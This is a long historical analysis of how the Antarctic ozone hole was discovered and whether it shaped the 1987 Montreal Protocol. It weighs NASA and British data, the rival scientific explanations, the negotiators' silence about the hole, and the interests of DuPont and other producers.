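NASA's Nimbus 7 satellite had carried two ozone instruments over Antarctica since 1978, but a ground station found the hole first. Benedick gave the usual explanation to the Senate committee in 2005, saying that satellite computers had automatically rejected any reading far below the range of existing predictive models. Bhartia and McPeters, two NASA scientists who worked on the data, agree in *The discovery of the Antarctic Ozone Hole* (2018) that the software set the low readings aside, but say that the readings were noticed before the British paper appeared.

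The satellite measured ultraviolet light scattered back from the atmosphere. The software converted this into an amount of ozone using 21 standard profiles, built from earlier measurements, with totals between 200 and 650 Dobson units. It could not reliably process readings far outside that range, so it flagged them. *What did NASA know? and when did they know it?* (Gavin 2017), a post by the climate scientist Gavin Schmidt, puts the threshold at 180 units. The limit was therefore based on earlier measurements, not on forecasts of ozone depletion.

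NASA was about nine months behind with its data and did not process the October 1983 readings until June 1984 (August, according to Gavin). According to Bhartia and McPeters, the team noticed the surge of flagged readings within hours. They first suspected the satellite instrument, which was well past its design life, and then looked for a ground station to check it against. The South Pole station had reported about 300 units for the same month, a normal value far above the satellite's. That reading was wrong because an operator had used the wrong channels on the station's instrument, but nobody knew this yet. The Halley data would have shown which reading was right, but the Survey did not send them to the world ozone archive in Canada. In October 1984 the South Pole team sent new readings directly to NASA, and these agreed with the satellite. That December the NASA scientists submitted an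 abstract on the low values for a conference in Prague the following August.

Farman was more critical of NASA. In a British Library interview, which a reader quotes beneath Gavin's article, he said that NASA's software had been flagging about 70 per cent of the October data and that no one was looking. But he also said NASA knew of the problem by about January 1985, months before his own paper came out, so he and NASA agree that the satellite team knew before publication. The abstract of December 1984 is stronger evidence than anyone's memory, and it refutes the claim that NASA found the low values only by going back to its data after May 1985. Flags did, however, keep the readings out of the normal output, and the team had to extend its standard profiles downward before it could map them.

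Poor communication did at least as much to delay the discovery. On 10 October 1983 Shanklin wrote to NASA's centre at Wallops Island, Virginia, reporting ozone values of about 200 units. He asked whether satellite data could confirm them and whether the 1982 eruption of El Chichón, a Mexican volcano, might be the cause. Wallops measured ozone from balloons and rockets, but another NASA centre, Goddard in Maryland, ran the satellite instruments. A manager forwarded the letter to a colleague at Wallops, and Bhartia and McPeters found no record that it went further. Shigeru Chubachi, a Japanese scientist, had also seen unusually low ozone at Syowa, another Antarctic station. He presented his results at a conference in 1984, but they attracted little notice.

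In August 1985 the NASA team presented its map in Prague, showing that the loss covered the whole continent. Rowland borrowed a copy of the image and gave it to the New York Times, which printed it on 7 November. NASA's full analysis followed in August 1986. Between October 1979 and October 1985, the lowest ozone values had fallen by 40 per cent, and even the ring of high values around the hole had fallen by 20 per cent. By the time the Vienna Group first met, in December 1986, the hole's existence was no longer in serious doubt.

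### Three explanations and what each predicted

Its cause was another matter. The chemical explanation had to overcome a difficulty, because in the cold, dark polar winter most chlorine should be locked up harmlessly in hydrogen chloride (HCl) and chlorine nitrate (ClONO₂). In 1986 Solomon, Garcia and colleagues, in *On the depletion of Antarctic ozone*, proposed that the two compounds react with each other on the particles of the thin clouds that form in the Antarctic stratosphere:

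HCl + ClONO₂ → Cl₂ + HNO₃

When the Sun returns in September, even visible light can split the chlorine gas (Cl₂) into atoms that destroy ozone. The reaction that forms the gas also converts reactive nitrogen into nitric acid, leaving less nitrogen dioxide to bind the chlorine again.

A second difficulty was that Molina and Rowland's cycle needs free oxygen atoms, which are scarce in the lower stratosphere under a low Sun. Another group of chemists suggested a cycle that does without them by using bromine:

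ClO + BrO → Cl + Br + O₂

Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

Br + O₃ → BrO + O₂

Together, the three steps turn two ozone molecules into three ordinary oxygen molecules. If this cycle mattered, both halons and CFCs would be partly responsible for the hole.

Supporters of a dynamical explanation thought the ozone had been displaced rather than destroyed. They proposed that air over the pole was rising in spring, carrying ozone-poor air from the lower atmosphere up to the heights where most ozone normally lies. This could explain the decline since the 1970s only if the circulation had also changed over that period. Farman thought his team's wind and temperature records had ruled this out "to a good first approximation", but he recalled that people kept telling him it was all transport.

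The remaining explanation was also chemical, but its cause was natural. The Sun's activity rises and falls over about 11 years and had peaked around 1980. An active Sun increases the production of nitrogen oxides high in the atmosphere. If these sank over the pole during the winter night, they could destroy ozone in spring through a catalytic cycle of their own. The timing did not fit this theory well, because the hole was still deepening in 1985, about five years after the peak. The Halley record, which began in 1957 near an even stronger solar maximum, also showed no similar hole at that time.

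The explanations led to different expectations about the air inside the hole, so measurements could in principle separate them:

| Explanation | Chlorine monoxide (ClO) | Nitrogen dioxide (NO₂) | Gases carried up from below | Future of the hole |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chlorine chemistry on cloud particles | Very high | Very low | No increase | Persists or deepens as chlorine rises |
| Upward movement of ozone-poor air | Low | No particular change | More abundant | Depends on the circulation |
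| Nitrogen oxides from the solar cycle | Low, because NO₂ binds it | High | No increase | Shrinks as the solar effect fades |

If either of the last two explanations was right, restricting CFCs would not help Antarctica. But neither gave governments any reason to doubt that chlorine destroyed ozone at 40 kilometres, which was the basis of the global projections.

### The expedition to McMurdo

In the southern spring of 1986, Susan Solomon, the American chemist behind the cloud hypothesis, led an expedition to take ground-based measurements at McMurdo, the US station in Antarctica. Robert Watson, the NASA official who chaired the international ozone assessment, said in a 1995 conversation, published as *Interview with Dr. Robert Watson* (2015), that the evidence from McMurdo pointed fairly clearly to man-made chlorine and bromine but did not definitively prove that they were the cause.

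Fahey told Sussman that three theories were still in circulation in 1987 and that researchers lacked the information to dismiss the two alternatives to the chemical theory. A team on the ground can look for the compounds that the chemical theory predicts, but it is much harder to tell from one fixed site whether air is rising through the hole. To settle the question, scientists had to fly instruments into the hole, and they began doing so in August 1987.

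Benedick (2001), in *Science, Policy, and Environment in the 21st Century*, recalled that the British government, then opposed to strong controls, stopped funding its Antarctic ozone scientists in 1985, and that the Chemical Manufacturers Association in the United States replaced the funding. The association did not favour controls either, Benedick wrote, but it wanted the uncertainty resolved one way or the other so that CFC producers could plan.

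### Three mentions in three sessions

The official reports of the Vienna Group's three sessions contain only three references to ozone loss over Antarctica. Two are in UNEP's *Draft Report of the Ad Hoc Working Group* (1986), which covers the first session. W. H. Mansfield, UNEP's deputy executive director, opened the meeting by citing recent events in the stratosphere, including a springtime hole that had been deepening over Antarctica for ten years and reported depletion over northern Europe. He said the evidence suggested that nations should take early steps, but did not tell delegates that the cause was in dispute. Later, the representative of Argentina expressed concern about increasing depletion near the southern tip of South America.

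No other delegation followed this up. The US representative did not mention Antarctica, but said that continuing research pointed to a serious threat and proposed a freeze followed by cuts of perhaps 95 per cent. Norway's representative spoke of scientific evidence of "general ozone depletion", a stronger claim than UNEP's summary supported. A scientific working group met during the session, but its task was to decide which chemicals the treaty should cover.

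At the second session, in February 1987, only Argentina raised the Antarctic hole. Its representative said that the observed depletion now extended almost to his country's southern border. According to UNEP's report of the speech, he asked for flexibility rather than a stricter treaty. He argued that industrialised countries caused more than 80 per cent of the pollution, and wanted developing countries to be able at least to continue producing and emitting at current levels. Argentina also preferred to control fully halogenated CFCs first and leave other substances for later.

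The US representative said that engineers building a bridge do not need proof that it will collapse before they add safeguards. He described the American proposal as the product of "rational concern" and not panic. The session's scientific group called for a new network of six to eight ground stations to detect changes in the atmosphere and link cause with effect. It again did not mention the Antarctic hole, the one large change that scientists had already detected.

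UNEP's report on the April session does not mention Antarctica. Tolba and Usher based their case for controls on the Würzburg projections. Norway's representative warned that ozone loss would be large at high latitudes, and the scientific subgroup repeated the two-dimensional models' projection of greater depletion there. Both were referring to future losses. The subgroup did receive a warning about the hole indirectly, through the Würzburg report.

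The preamble to a draft treaty that the chairman issued in February likewise had the parties recognise "the possibility" that worldwide emissions could significantly deplete ozone. It did not commit any government to the view that CFCs had already done so anywhere.

### A decision, an understanding or an omission

UNEP's reports record no decision or proposal to exclude the hole. Mansfield and the Argentine representative both mentioned it without any recorded objection, which rules out a formal prohibition. Heads of delegation may still have agreed informally to leave it out. The reports compress days of debate into a few pages, and they give only the outcome of Tolba's private consultations in April, which continued in Brussels in June.

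Benedick gave a scientific explanation for leaving the hole out. In a footnote to his 2001 article, as in his Senate testimony, he recalled that most scientists saw an anomaly that did not fit the models and might be natural. He does not describe an agreement among delegations to set it aside in either account. Uncertainty about the cause is a better reason for leaving the hole out than its poor fit with the models. The poor fit showed that the models lacked something important, and it was no reason to trust their more reassuring results elsewhere.

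Robert Reinstein, an American trade official who was Benedick's alternate in Montreal, recalled the discovery of the hole as one of the big events affecting the negotiations in an oral history published by ADST, an American archive of diplomats' recollections. His first negotiating session was in April 1987, and UNEP's report of that session does not mention the hole. The two sources are compatible if delegates were thinking about the hole, or discussing it outside the meeting room, while they argued about growth rates inside. But Reinstein did not say how it affected anyone's position, and he was speaking long after scientists had established the cause.

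Watson comes closest to describing a deliberate choice. He told his interviewer he had held that the US government should make its case as if there were no Antarctic hole. He said the discovery was "irrelevant on paper" for the government because it had already decided to push for a freeze and a 50 per cent cut. His memory of the details is loose, since the American proposal of December 1986 had gone much further than 50 per cent. But the American statements at all three sessions make no use of the hole in UNEP's reports, which supports his main point.

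At most, the evidence indicates that the American side deliberately left the hole out of the talks and that almost everyone else also left it out. Other governments may have reasoned as Watson did, or they may simply have followed UNEP's agenda, which was built around emissions, chemicals and projections.

### Why leave out the most striking evidence?

Watson's reason was tactical as well as scientific. He believed that the global threat justified a treaty whether or not CFCs had caused the hole. If governments said they were acting because chlorine and bromine had caused it, and the aircraft measurements then showed otherwise, the argument would "backfire completely". Opponents could have said that the treaty had lost its basis, even though the global projections would have supported it as strongly as before.

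The argument is that leaving the hole out would be an easier mistake to correct than relying on it. If governments left it out and scientists then traced it to chlorine, the treaty would be too weak, but the parties could tighten it at the review planned for 1990. If governments relied on the hole and it proved natural, they would have to defend controls on grounds they had treated as secondary, against companies and governments with a new reason to distrust the science. Aircraft measurements were only months away, so leaving the hole out for the time being carried little risk, provided that the review was a genuine one. Watson was fairly confident that the new data would be good, but he said afterwards that he had been surprised by how well they established cause and effect.

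By setting the hole aside altogether, negotiators avoided a weak claim about its cause, but they also gave up a strong argument about the limits of their projections. Ozone had fallen by a third or more in a region where the models showed no such loss, so the models could miss large losses. A government could reasonably have cited this as grounds for deeper cuts, or at least for a wider margin of safety, without claiming that CFCs were to blame. The modellers at Würzburg drew a similar conclusion when they suggested a provision for prompt response to unexpected changes.

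Watson said that, as chair of a neutral assessment, he had avoided taking a public stand on regulation. But he said that when a senator pressed him after the Vienna Convention of 1985, he had recommended at least a global freeze and a cut of about 20 per cent. He also described his advice about the hole as an opinion he gave when people asked for it.

As chair of the assessment, he had access to NASA's data and showed European politicians satellite images of a hole the size of the Antarctic continent, while trying to make clear that nobody had proved human activity was the cause. He thought the images had an effect and that the discovery was very important for the Europeans, though he called this "a very personal deduction". In the UNEP reports, however, the European Community's representatives never mentioned Antarctica when they explained why they were moving towards cuts.

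## Whether the hole shaped the treaty all the same

Watson's guess that satellite pictures of the hole moved European politicians bears on a dispute that political scientists took up soon after the signing. Delegates barely mentioned Antarctica in their sessions, but they read newspapers, so the hole could have influenced them anyway. Benedick and Peter Haas, a political scientist at the University of Massachusetts, argue that expert agreement on the science moved governments. Karen Litfin, a scholar of international relations, replied that the experts agreed on too little to have that effect. In her view, the hole changed which interpretations of the evidence a government could comfortably defend, even though negotiators claimed not to be considering it.

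### Haas's network of experts

Haas called the group he credited an "epistemic community". Grundmann (2002) quotes his definition in *Transnational Policy Networks and the Role of Advocacy Scientists*. The members are specialists who share underlying values, beliefs about cause and effect, and criteria for judging whether knowledge is valid, and who pursue common policy goals. Members of an ordinary scientific field need not share policy goals, since chemists who accept the same reaction rates can disagree about what governments should do.

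*Banning chlorofluorocarbons* (Haas, 1992) applied the idea of an epistemic community to ozone. UCLouvain's *The epistemic community for the protection of the ozone layer* lists the community's members according to Haas. They include Rowland, Molina, Cicerone, Stolarski, Watson and Farman, as well as two US State Department officials, Benedick and John Negroponte.

In Haas's account, members gathered information, passed it to governments and CFC manufacturers, and helped both form their policies. Sometimes they persuaded individuals, and sometimes they took over the channels through which decisions had to pass. Their influence on the US government and on DuPont, the largest producer, mattered most. Once those two had changed position, other governments and firms faced a different situation, whatever they thought of the science. Haas therefore does not have to show that ministers in London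 or Tokyo found the projections convincing.

His evidence comes from UNEP and State Department files and from more than 35 interviews he held between 1988 and 1990 in the United States, Britain, France and Nairobi, where UNEP has its headquarters. Interviews are a good way to learn who advised whom, but a weaker guide to what people believed in 1986, because by 1988 everyone knew how things had turned out. Benedick's agreement with Haas is not independent support, since Benedick belongs to the community Haas describes.

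The group may also not have met the definition of an epistemic community. Rowland called publicly for a ban on CFCs in spray cans and later for a general ban, and many colleagues regarded him as an extremist in the 1970s and early 1980s. Watson said he had avoided taking any public stand on regulation. Grundmann, a sociologist who interviewed several of the scientists, argues that strictly speaking no such community existed before the joint international assessments. Watson told Grundmann that six bodies had produced separate reports on ozone, that industry dwelt on the differences between them, and that he had therefore worked towards a single assessment. If Grundmann is right, Haas's theory could at best explain the period from early 1986, when that assessment appeared and the hole was already public.

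### Litfin's reply

Litfin set out to apply Haas's theory to the ozone case but found that her evidence did not support it. Parson (1997), in *International Environmental Negotiations*, reviewed her book, *Ozone Discourses* (1994). By his account, she argues that scientists did not fully agree on the science available to negotiators, and that this science could not by itself imply a policy. She also argues that someone had to add social and economic assumptions, above all about future growth in CFC use, to turn the chemistry into a claim that a minister could use, and that the result allowed several interpretations, though not unlimited ones, which suited different interests.

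UNEP's growth scenarios support her last two points. A delegate who accepted every reaction rate in the models could still conclude that governments could wait or that they had to act, depending on the scenario. Litfin therefore treats the 1986 shift of attention to long-term growth as a crucial reframing of the problem.

She claims that the hole made some of these framings more acceptable and others less so, even though nobody had reliably attributed it to CFCs. This is plausible, because a government could find the projections reassuring only if it believed both that emissions would grow slowly and that the models were not missing any large losses. The hole undermined the second belief but not the first, so an official who relied on a low projection after 1985 would have found it harder to defend, even if no delegate ever challenged him on it in a session.

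Litfin calls the people who interpreted the science "knowledge brokers". They were low-level officials in government ministries with enough technical training to read the research, and ministers and negotiators learned of it mainly through them. According to Parson's summary, she argues that these brokers inevitably manipulated scientific results for political ends when they turned them into rhetorical positions. The EPA staff who prepared the nine emission cases for Würzburg seem to fit the description. They did not alter the chemistry, but their growth assumptions largely determined whether a freeze would look adequate.

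Haas and Litfin agree on more than this suggests. The publisher's description of Litfin's *Ozone Discourses* also credits the treaties to a small group of experts without conventional political or economic resources, and Haas includes officials as well as scientists in his community. But Haas holds that the experts brought governments a shared conclusion, while Litfin holds that they selected and presented one of several conclusions the science allowed. India Environment Portal's *Science backs the politically correct* (1995), another review of her book, reports that she attributes the influence of experts who recommended policies to their persuasiveness and their standing as authorities.

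Parson thought Litfin's main contribution was negative, in showing that science could not have been as dominant or as unambiguous an influence as Benedick and Haas claimed. Of the three books he reviewed, only hers had enough detail for a reader to trace how scientific claims entered the talks. But she offered no specific rival hypothesis and did not examine other causes systematically. She admitted that her approach could not test alternatives, because the explanation depended too much on context. That weakens her claim about the hole in particular. An influence on what people found acceptable would leave little trace in official reports, so the delegates' silence is not evidence for or against it.

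Parson also objected to her remark that negotiators who agree on the facts are, almost by definition, more likely to agree on policy. Governments that disagree about the future can still make a bargain that depends on how things turn out. The protocol was partly a bargain of this kind, because its review clause let a government sign without giving up its doubts about the projections. To that extent, governments could agree without a scientific consensus or a winning interpretation.

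### Assessments or alarm

Parson later wrote his own history, *Protecting the Ozone Layer* (2003). According to the publisher's summary, he argues that formal assessments gave scientific claims a power to change the behaviour of governments and companies that the claims lacked by themselves, "however well known and verified". Unlike Haas, he credits an institution rather than a like-minded group. His thesis also counts against the simplest story about the hole, in which governments responded because a shocking discovery became famous, since he holds that fame would not have been enough.

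Grundmann gives the hole a much larger role. In *The role of expertise in governance processes* he writes that it was officially not a topic in Montreal but did influence the negotiations. Before 1985 people had talked of a gradual thinning of the ozone layer, a loss of perhaps 10 or 20 per cent over a century. The phrase "ozone hole", which Grundmann credits to Rowland, suggested a sudden puncture, and press coverage rose sharply once newspapers began to present the hole as a scientific fact. In December 1986, the month the Vienna Group first met, Rowland told the New York Times that the Antarctic loss had turned a plausible computer hypothesis into "a current reality and cause for concern". Scientists who had spent a decade arguing for controls were ready to use the discovery, and Grundmann thinks the concern they aroused influenced the decision more than the assessments did. He sees the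 assessments as legitimising a decision that had other causes.

He also believes the hole changed DuPont's position. In a 1975 advertisement the company had promised to stop making the offending compounds if reputable evidence showed that they endangered health, and in 1986 it signalled that it would no longer oppose international controls. But in *Ozone and climate governance* (2018) he offers a commercial reason why American producers reconsidered in 1986. The American ban on most CFC spray cans had given their European competitors an advantage, which a treaty would remove. Both explanations could be partly true. The date of the change fits either one, so it does not show that the hole was the cause.

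His press figures also support his case less than they first appear to. He counted two reports on the subject in the German press in the weeks before the signing and eight in the New York Times alone, which matches the contrast between an active American government and a reluctant European Community. Yet West Germany was the member state that argued most strongly against waiting for proof, and Nature reported in May 1987 that it was working towards eliminating CFCs by 2000. German papers may have covered the hole more heavily in earlier months, which his count leaves out. Even so, the amount of coverage just before Montreal did not match how far a government was willing to go.

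### The order of events

Some people at the time believed the hole was making governments act faster. The New Zealand newspaper *The Press* reported on 4 August 1987, in *Protocol expected to help save ozone*, that growing concern among scientists had hastened the protocol, "particularly since the discovery two years ago" of the hole. The newspaper made this claim in its own words, but the article also drew on an interview with Tom Clarkson, an atmospheric chemist who represented New Zealand in the talks. He said scientists were now more confident that CFCs were depleting ozone, and compared the link to the one between smoking and cancer, which was also hard to prove. The article is better evidence than later recollections because it was written before the aircraft findings over Antarctica were known.

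Many popular accounts give the discovery of the hole a larger role. Jehn, in a 2026 blog post, writes that things started to move only after the discovery, and IISD's *Healing the Ozone Layer Through Diplomacy* describes the protocol as "spurred on" by it. Historical errors make this version look stronger than it is. IISD gives the American restrictions on spray cans as an example of the swift action that followed the discovery, but they date from the 1970s. The National Security Archive's *Ronald Reagan Climate Hero* (2024) describes the 1985 paper as finding that CFCs were to blame, but Farman and colleagues had only suggested a link.

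Before May 1985 the United States, Canada, Sweden and Norway had already restricted spray cans, and several of the governments that favoured controls had put a joint proposal to UNEP in 1984. In March 1985 governments adopted the Vienna Convention, an agreement on research and cooperation without binding limits on CFCs. At the last moment the United States and its allies introduced a separate resolution, which *Ozone Diplomacy* (a 2019 essay from Central College in Iowa, not Benedick's book) quotes. The resolution authorised UNEP to hold a workshop and then reopen negotiations "with a 1987 target" for a legally binding protocol. A few NASA scientists had seen the low Antarctic readings by then, but nothing suggests that the delegates in Vienna had heard of them. The hole therefore cannot have started the negotiations or set their timetable, and the Leesburg workshop was the second part of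 one that governments had called for before Farman's paper appeared.

However, diplomats often miss their targets, and the resolution did not specify how deep the cuts should be. The American position changed most between May 1985 and the end of 1986. The State Department issued its principles for a protocol on 3 November 1986, a month before its delegation asked the Vienna Group for near-total cuts. If the hole had a large effect on the treaty, it was probably through this change in the American position. Goodman and Bogart state in *The Negotiations Leading to the 1987 Montreal Protocol*, a Georgetown University teaching case, that the hole's discovery prompted the Reagan administration to intensify its discussions with industry and foreign governments.

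The hole's influence is hard to isolate because so much else happened in the same eighteen months. The international assessment appeared, CFC sales were growing again, and analysts turned from constant emissions to growth scenarios. A legal petition had also compelled the EPA to draw up an action plan on ozone, according to Morris. A reader's online notes on an earlier chapter by Parson, *Edward A. Parson. 1993. Protecting the Ozone Layer* (2011), date American leadership from early 1986, a few months after the New York Times printed NASA's map of the hole and at about the time the assessment came out. Watson's recollection that the government had "already" decided on cuts doesn't help much either. He can hardly have meant before May 1985, since the State Department set out its principles only in late 1986.

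After December 1986 it was mainly the Europeans who changed their position. At the end of February 1987 Winfried Lang, the Austrian diplomat who chaired the talks, thought a cut of no more than 10 to 20 per cent was feasible over the next decade, according to a New York Times report cited by Grundmann. By April the delegates had accepted 20 per cent. In August Clarkson recalled that the Community had at first resisted any cut, and correctly predicted that it would agree to 50 per cent.

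The hole had been public knowledge for almost two years when this shift began, so its discovery alone does not explain the timing. Other influences were more recent. The Würzburg comparison took place in April. Benedick, in a passage Grundmann quotes from his book, recalled that American environmentalists campaigning in Britain only began to prompt television interviews, press articles and questions in Parliament in early 1987. That April the British government asked the State Department to restrain the campaigners. Haas notes that the Community first worked out its positions in a committee of the past, present and future holders of its rotating presidency. Britain's turn on this committee ended in mid-1987, and the remaining members could then support stricter controls, although Britain could still block them in the full committee.

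The hole could still have shaped the treaty, because campaigners and journalists may have relied on it heavily. Lang later wrote that the American delegation had used constant contact with the media to raise public expectations and so press reluctant Europeans to agree. He left it to later research to determine whether this pressure or a rethinking within Europe had made the Community more flexible. Ten days before the signing, the Observer, a British newspaper, ran the headline "Cancer-Causing Hole in the Sky Is Man-Made". At least some of the British public were thus reading that the cause was settled while the negotiators were still treating it as an open question.

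### Decisive, or only faster

If the hole was decisive, then without it governments would have signed nothing in September 1987, or perhaps only a freeze. A more modest claim is that they were heading for substantial cuts anyway and the hole brought them there sooner. The dates fit the modest claim better, since governments had already decided to aim for a binding protocol in 1987 before they knew of the hole. But the dates cannot show that they would have gone as far as 50 per cent without it.

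Internal papers from 1985 and 1986 would be the best evidence on the American side. If officials at the EPA and the State Department were drafting deep cuts before the hole became widely known, or justified them to their superiors by growth in CFC use alone, then the hole at most sped up the treaty. If the percentages in their drafts rose after briefings on Antarctica while the growth projections stayed the same, the case for a decisive influence would be much stronger. DuPont's papers from 1986 could show whether its managers worried about the hole, the new projections or their European competitors.

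For the Community, the step to examine is its move from a 20 to a 50 per cent cut between April and September 1987. Minutes in which ministers cited public alarm about Antarctica would support Grundmann. If they cited the Würzburg results, that would favour Haas or Parson, and if they talked mostly about trade and market share, it would favour the business-interest explanations that Falkner (2005) sets out in *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection*. Comparing countries would also help, though fear of the hole evidently did not always lead to demands for stricter controls. Argentina, the only country recorded as raising the hole in the sessions, wanted more flexible ones.

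Even with such papers, the two claims might be hard to separate. Szell, whose chapter on the negotiations Parson also reviewed, argued that the dispute over how fast to negotiate was a proxy for the dispute over how strict the controls should be. Advocates of controls used periods of high public concern to speed up the talks, and the measures they won stayed in place after the concern had faded. If he is right, the hole may also have led governments to agree to deeper cuts by making them hurry.

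## Whether governments led or followed industry, the public and their own interests

Admirers of the treaty also claim that the negotiators moved ahead of industry and the public. Benedick told the Senate committee in 2005 that powerful governments had joined global economic interests in "adamant opposition" to controls, and that most other governments and peoples were unaware of the threat or indifferent to it. An Indian diplomat had told him early in the talks, "Rich man's problem – rich man's solution." Benedick thought the parties accepted substantial short-term costs to guard against dangers that were still speculative. Critics doubt that the costs were substantial, or that industry's opposition was solid by 1987. Some also doubt that the treaty changed what governments did.

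### What industry would accept

DuPont looked for CFC substitutes early and then stopped. Dialogue Earth's *Technology was the key factor in saving the ozone layer* reports that the company identified HFC-134a, later the leading replacement, in 1976 and patented a process for making it in 1980. In the early 1980s, after the Academy had lowered its estimates of ozone loss and the Reagan administration had taken office, DuPont stopped funding this research, according to Maxwell and Briscoe's *There's Money in the Air* (1997). Richard Heckert, later DuPont's chairman, wrote that the substitutes "could never hope to compete" because they cost more. DuPont had meanwhile helped organise the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy, a group of American producers and users, to resist a 1980 EPA proposal to extend controls beyond spray cans.

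DuPont began to reconsider in June 1986. Two of its scientists, Joe Steed and Mac McFarland, ran models with growing CFC production and found significant ozone loss in almost every scenario. They concluded that production should stay at its existing level, and senior managers agreed. DuPont then waited for the Alliance to move first. In September the Alliance supported a negotiated global limit on future growth in capacity to make fully halogenated CFCs, the durable kinds that contain no hydrogen. Its chairman, Richard Barnett, described this position in EPA Journal's *Our Fragile Atmosphere* (1986).

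In its own statement, issued with a letter dated 26 September 1986, DuPont supported a protocol under the Vienna Convention. The company thought it prudent to limit worldwide emissions, though it saw no immediate hazard at current levels. It said that substitutes could be on sale in volume in about five years, given incentives that neither the market nor regulators had yet provided.

By this time, neither the Alliance nor DuPont was waiting for proof. Barnett wrote that the science did not show any actual risk from current use. But all the models showed that large growth might contribute to significant ozone depletion late in the twenty-first century, and he thought it wrong to ignore a possible risk to future generations. DuPont argued that scientists might need decades to determine a safe growth rate. American industry had therefore accepted a modest precautionary argument three months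 before the Vienna Group first met.

European producers were more reluctant. They suspected that DuPont had made a technical breakthrough, and by 1987 they would accept only a limit that left room for some growth.

| Date | Who | Limit on CFCs they proposed or accepted |
|---|---|---|
| September 1986 | American producers' and users' alliance | Slower growth of world production capacity |
| September 1986 | DuPont | A limit on world emissions, but no immediate reduction |
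| December 1986 | US government | A freeze, then cuts of perhaps 95% |
| 1987 | European producers | A limit that allowed some growth in output |
| April 1987 | European Community | A freeze, then one automatic cut of 20% |
| September 1987 | Parties to the treaty | A freeze, then cuts to 80% and 50% of the 1986 level |

The treaty was much stricter than the Alliance's limit. If that limit had let production grow by 1.5 per cent a year, output by 1998 would have been about 20 per cent above the 1986 level, whereas the treaty required developed countries to halve theirs. Companies that used CFCs objected even to milder measures. In April 1987 John McKirdy, who ran Dow Chemical's American polyurethane business, warned that a ban or limit "could be a disaster for our industry". A trade magazine reported his words, and a defendant later read them out at an English trial (transcript in McSpotlight,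 1994).

DuPont had not changed its view by the time of the signing. A spokeswoman told the Los Angeles Times that the treaty's cutbacks were unnecessary because there was "no imminent hazard to humans or the environment". She said substitutes were still five to seven years away and would cost two to five times as much as CFCs.

The cut was smaller than it looked. Industrialised countries could make up to 15 per cent more CFCs if they exported them to developing countries, and the Soviet Union could finish plants it was already building. David Doniger of the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, put the real reduction at 35 per cent. In December, when the EPA proposed American regulations to carry out the treaty, the Alliance's director, Kevin Fay, said he was glad the agency had "stuck closely to the international accord", according to the Los Angeles Times'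 *EPA Seeks Curbs on Ozone-Depleting Chemicals*. Governments went well beyond what the producers had offered, but by 1987 the leading American producers were disputing how strict the controls should be rather than whether any were needed.

### Whether DuPont stood to gain

Maxwell and Briscoe argue that DuPont had a commercial reason to want an international agreement. It owned nearly a quarter of the world's capacity to make CFCs, but the business had become less profitable after the American market for CFC sprays collapsed in the 1970s. The collapse left manufacturers with too many plants, and CFC prices stayed flat in real terms for more than a decade. DuPont could expect better margins on substitutes because they would sell for five to ten times the price of CFC-11 and CFC-12, and few rivals had the engineering skill and capital to make them.

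Customers would not pay more for substitutes while they could still buy CFCs. Only governments could remove the cheaper product from sale, and they had to do it internationally, or producers elsewhere would take the market. Even a freeze would help, because makers of refrigerators and air conditioners would not plan their growth around a chemical that might run short. They would not resist very hard either, because the refrigerant was a small part of the price of a new appliance. Michael Parr, a DuPont manager, later said that companies in this industry make money "at the beginning and the end of a life cycle", according to MIT Sloan Management Review's *Why It Pays to Become a Rule Maker*.

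Joseph Glas, who headed DuPont's Freon division and signed its September 1986 statement, wrote that the company's position had evolved with the best available scientific information (Glas, in *Du Pont's position on CFCs*). The work by Steed and McFarland partly supports him, because it preceded the statement and used the same growth assumptions that were changing minds at UNEP and the EPA. In late 1986 a company spokesman also cited ozone loss over Antarctica, as Montague reported in a newsletter. But the September statement does not mention Antarctica, and it cites the flat record of total ozone to defend the company's earlier caution.

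Besides profit, Maxwell and Briscoe stress the political effect of the ozone hole and the threat of American regulation. Steed and Fay believed that strict domestic rules were inevitable unless industry acted. The EPA wanted to phase out CFCs within ten years and DuPont wanted 20 to 30, so for DuPont the treaty was a milder prospect than domestic rules. If DuPont had cared only about selling substitutes as soon as possible, it would have had less reason to ask for so much time.

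The profits were also far from certain. In 1990 Congress taxed the windfall that producers could earn as CFCs became scarce. It also restricted HCFCs, the less durable compounds that DuPont hoped would meet up to 40 per cent of future demand. DuPont was therefore taking a gamble, although these later setbacks cannot show what its managers expected in 1986.

The profit motive also explains some companies' behavior better than others'. Maxwell and Briscoe say that DuPont and the European producers had the same long-term economic interests, yet the Europeans resisted cuts throughout the negotiations. They had more to lose in the short term because they still sold CFCs for spray cans, which American firms largely did not. And no producer could expect to earn anything from substitutes until it believed that governments would restrict CFCs. An interest in substitutes can explain why DuPont, the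 largest producer, did not fight the treaty harder, but not why governments wanted restrictions.

### How far the public pushed

Pollsters who surveyed Americans in December 1987 and January 1988 found little sign of public demand for action on ozone. According to Dialogue Earth, ozone depletion ranked fourteenth of 28 environmental problems, behind farm runoff and contaminated tap water, and fewer than half of respondents expressed serious concern about it.

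The poll took place after the signing, when news from Antarctica had given people more reason to worry than during the talks. That strengthens the case that the public was not driving the negotiators. But some respondents may have ranked the problem lower because governments had just announced a solution. A ranking also doesn't measure support for a treaty, since a person can worry more about tap water and still approve of controls on CFCs.

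Press coverage suggests the same indifference in earlier years. Dialogue Earth cites the UN's official history of the ozone issue, which found very few stories in the American, British, Chinese and Soviet press between 1977 and 1985. The New York Times ran about 20 in 1982, more than ten leading newspapers together printed in any other year. The count shows that governments negotiated the Vienna Convention without much publicity. But it ends in 1985, just as the ozone hole was becoming news, so it does not cover 1986 and 1987, when governments negotiated the protocol.

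The main evidence that governments followed comes from the mid-1970s, when American consumers turned against spray cans faster than the government did. The campaign against the cans reached the television comedy *All in the Family*, in which a character berated his wife for using one, according to the EPA Journal. In June 1975 Johnson Wax, a large maker of household products, announced that it would stop using CFC propellants, and other companies followed. Consumers and manufacturers had made much of the change before the EPA banned most uses of CFCs in spray cans in 1978. Spray cans accounted for more than half of American CFC consumption in 1974 and for less than 5 per cent in 1978.

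These consumers acted on a hypothesis, before anyone had observed any loss of ozone. Cass Sunstein, an American legal scholar, thinks they did so because skin cancer is easy to picture and giving up a spray can is no hardship (Sunstein (2007), in *Of Montreal and Kyoto*). The replacement propellants were also cheaper. The boycott therefore shows that a public can be ahead of its government when precaution requires almost no sacrifice, but it is weak evidence of what people would have accepted for refrigerators.

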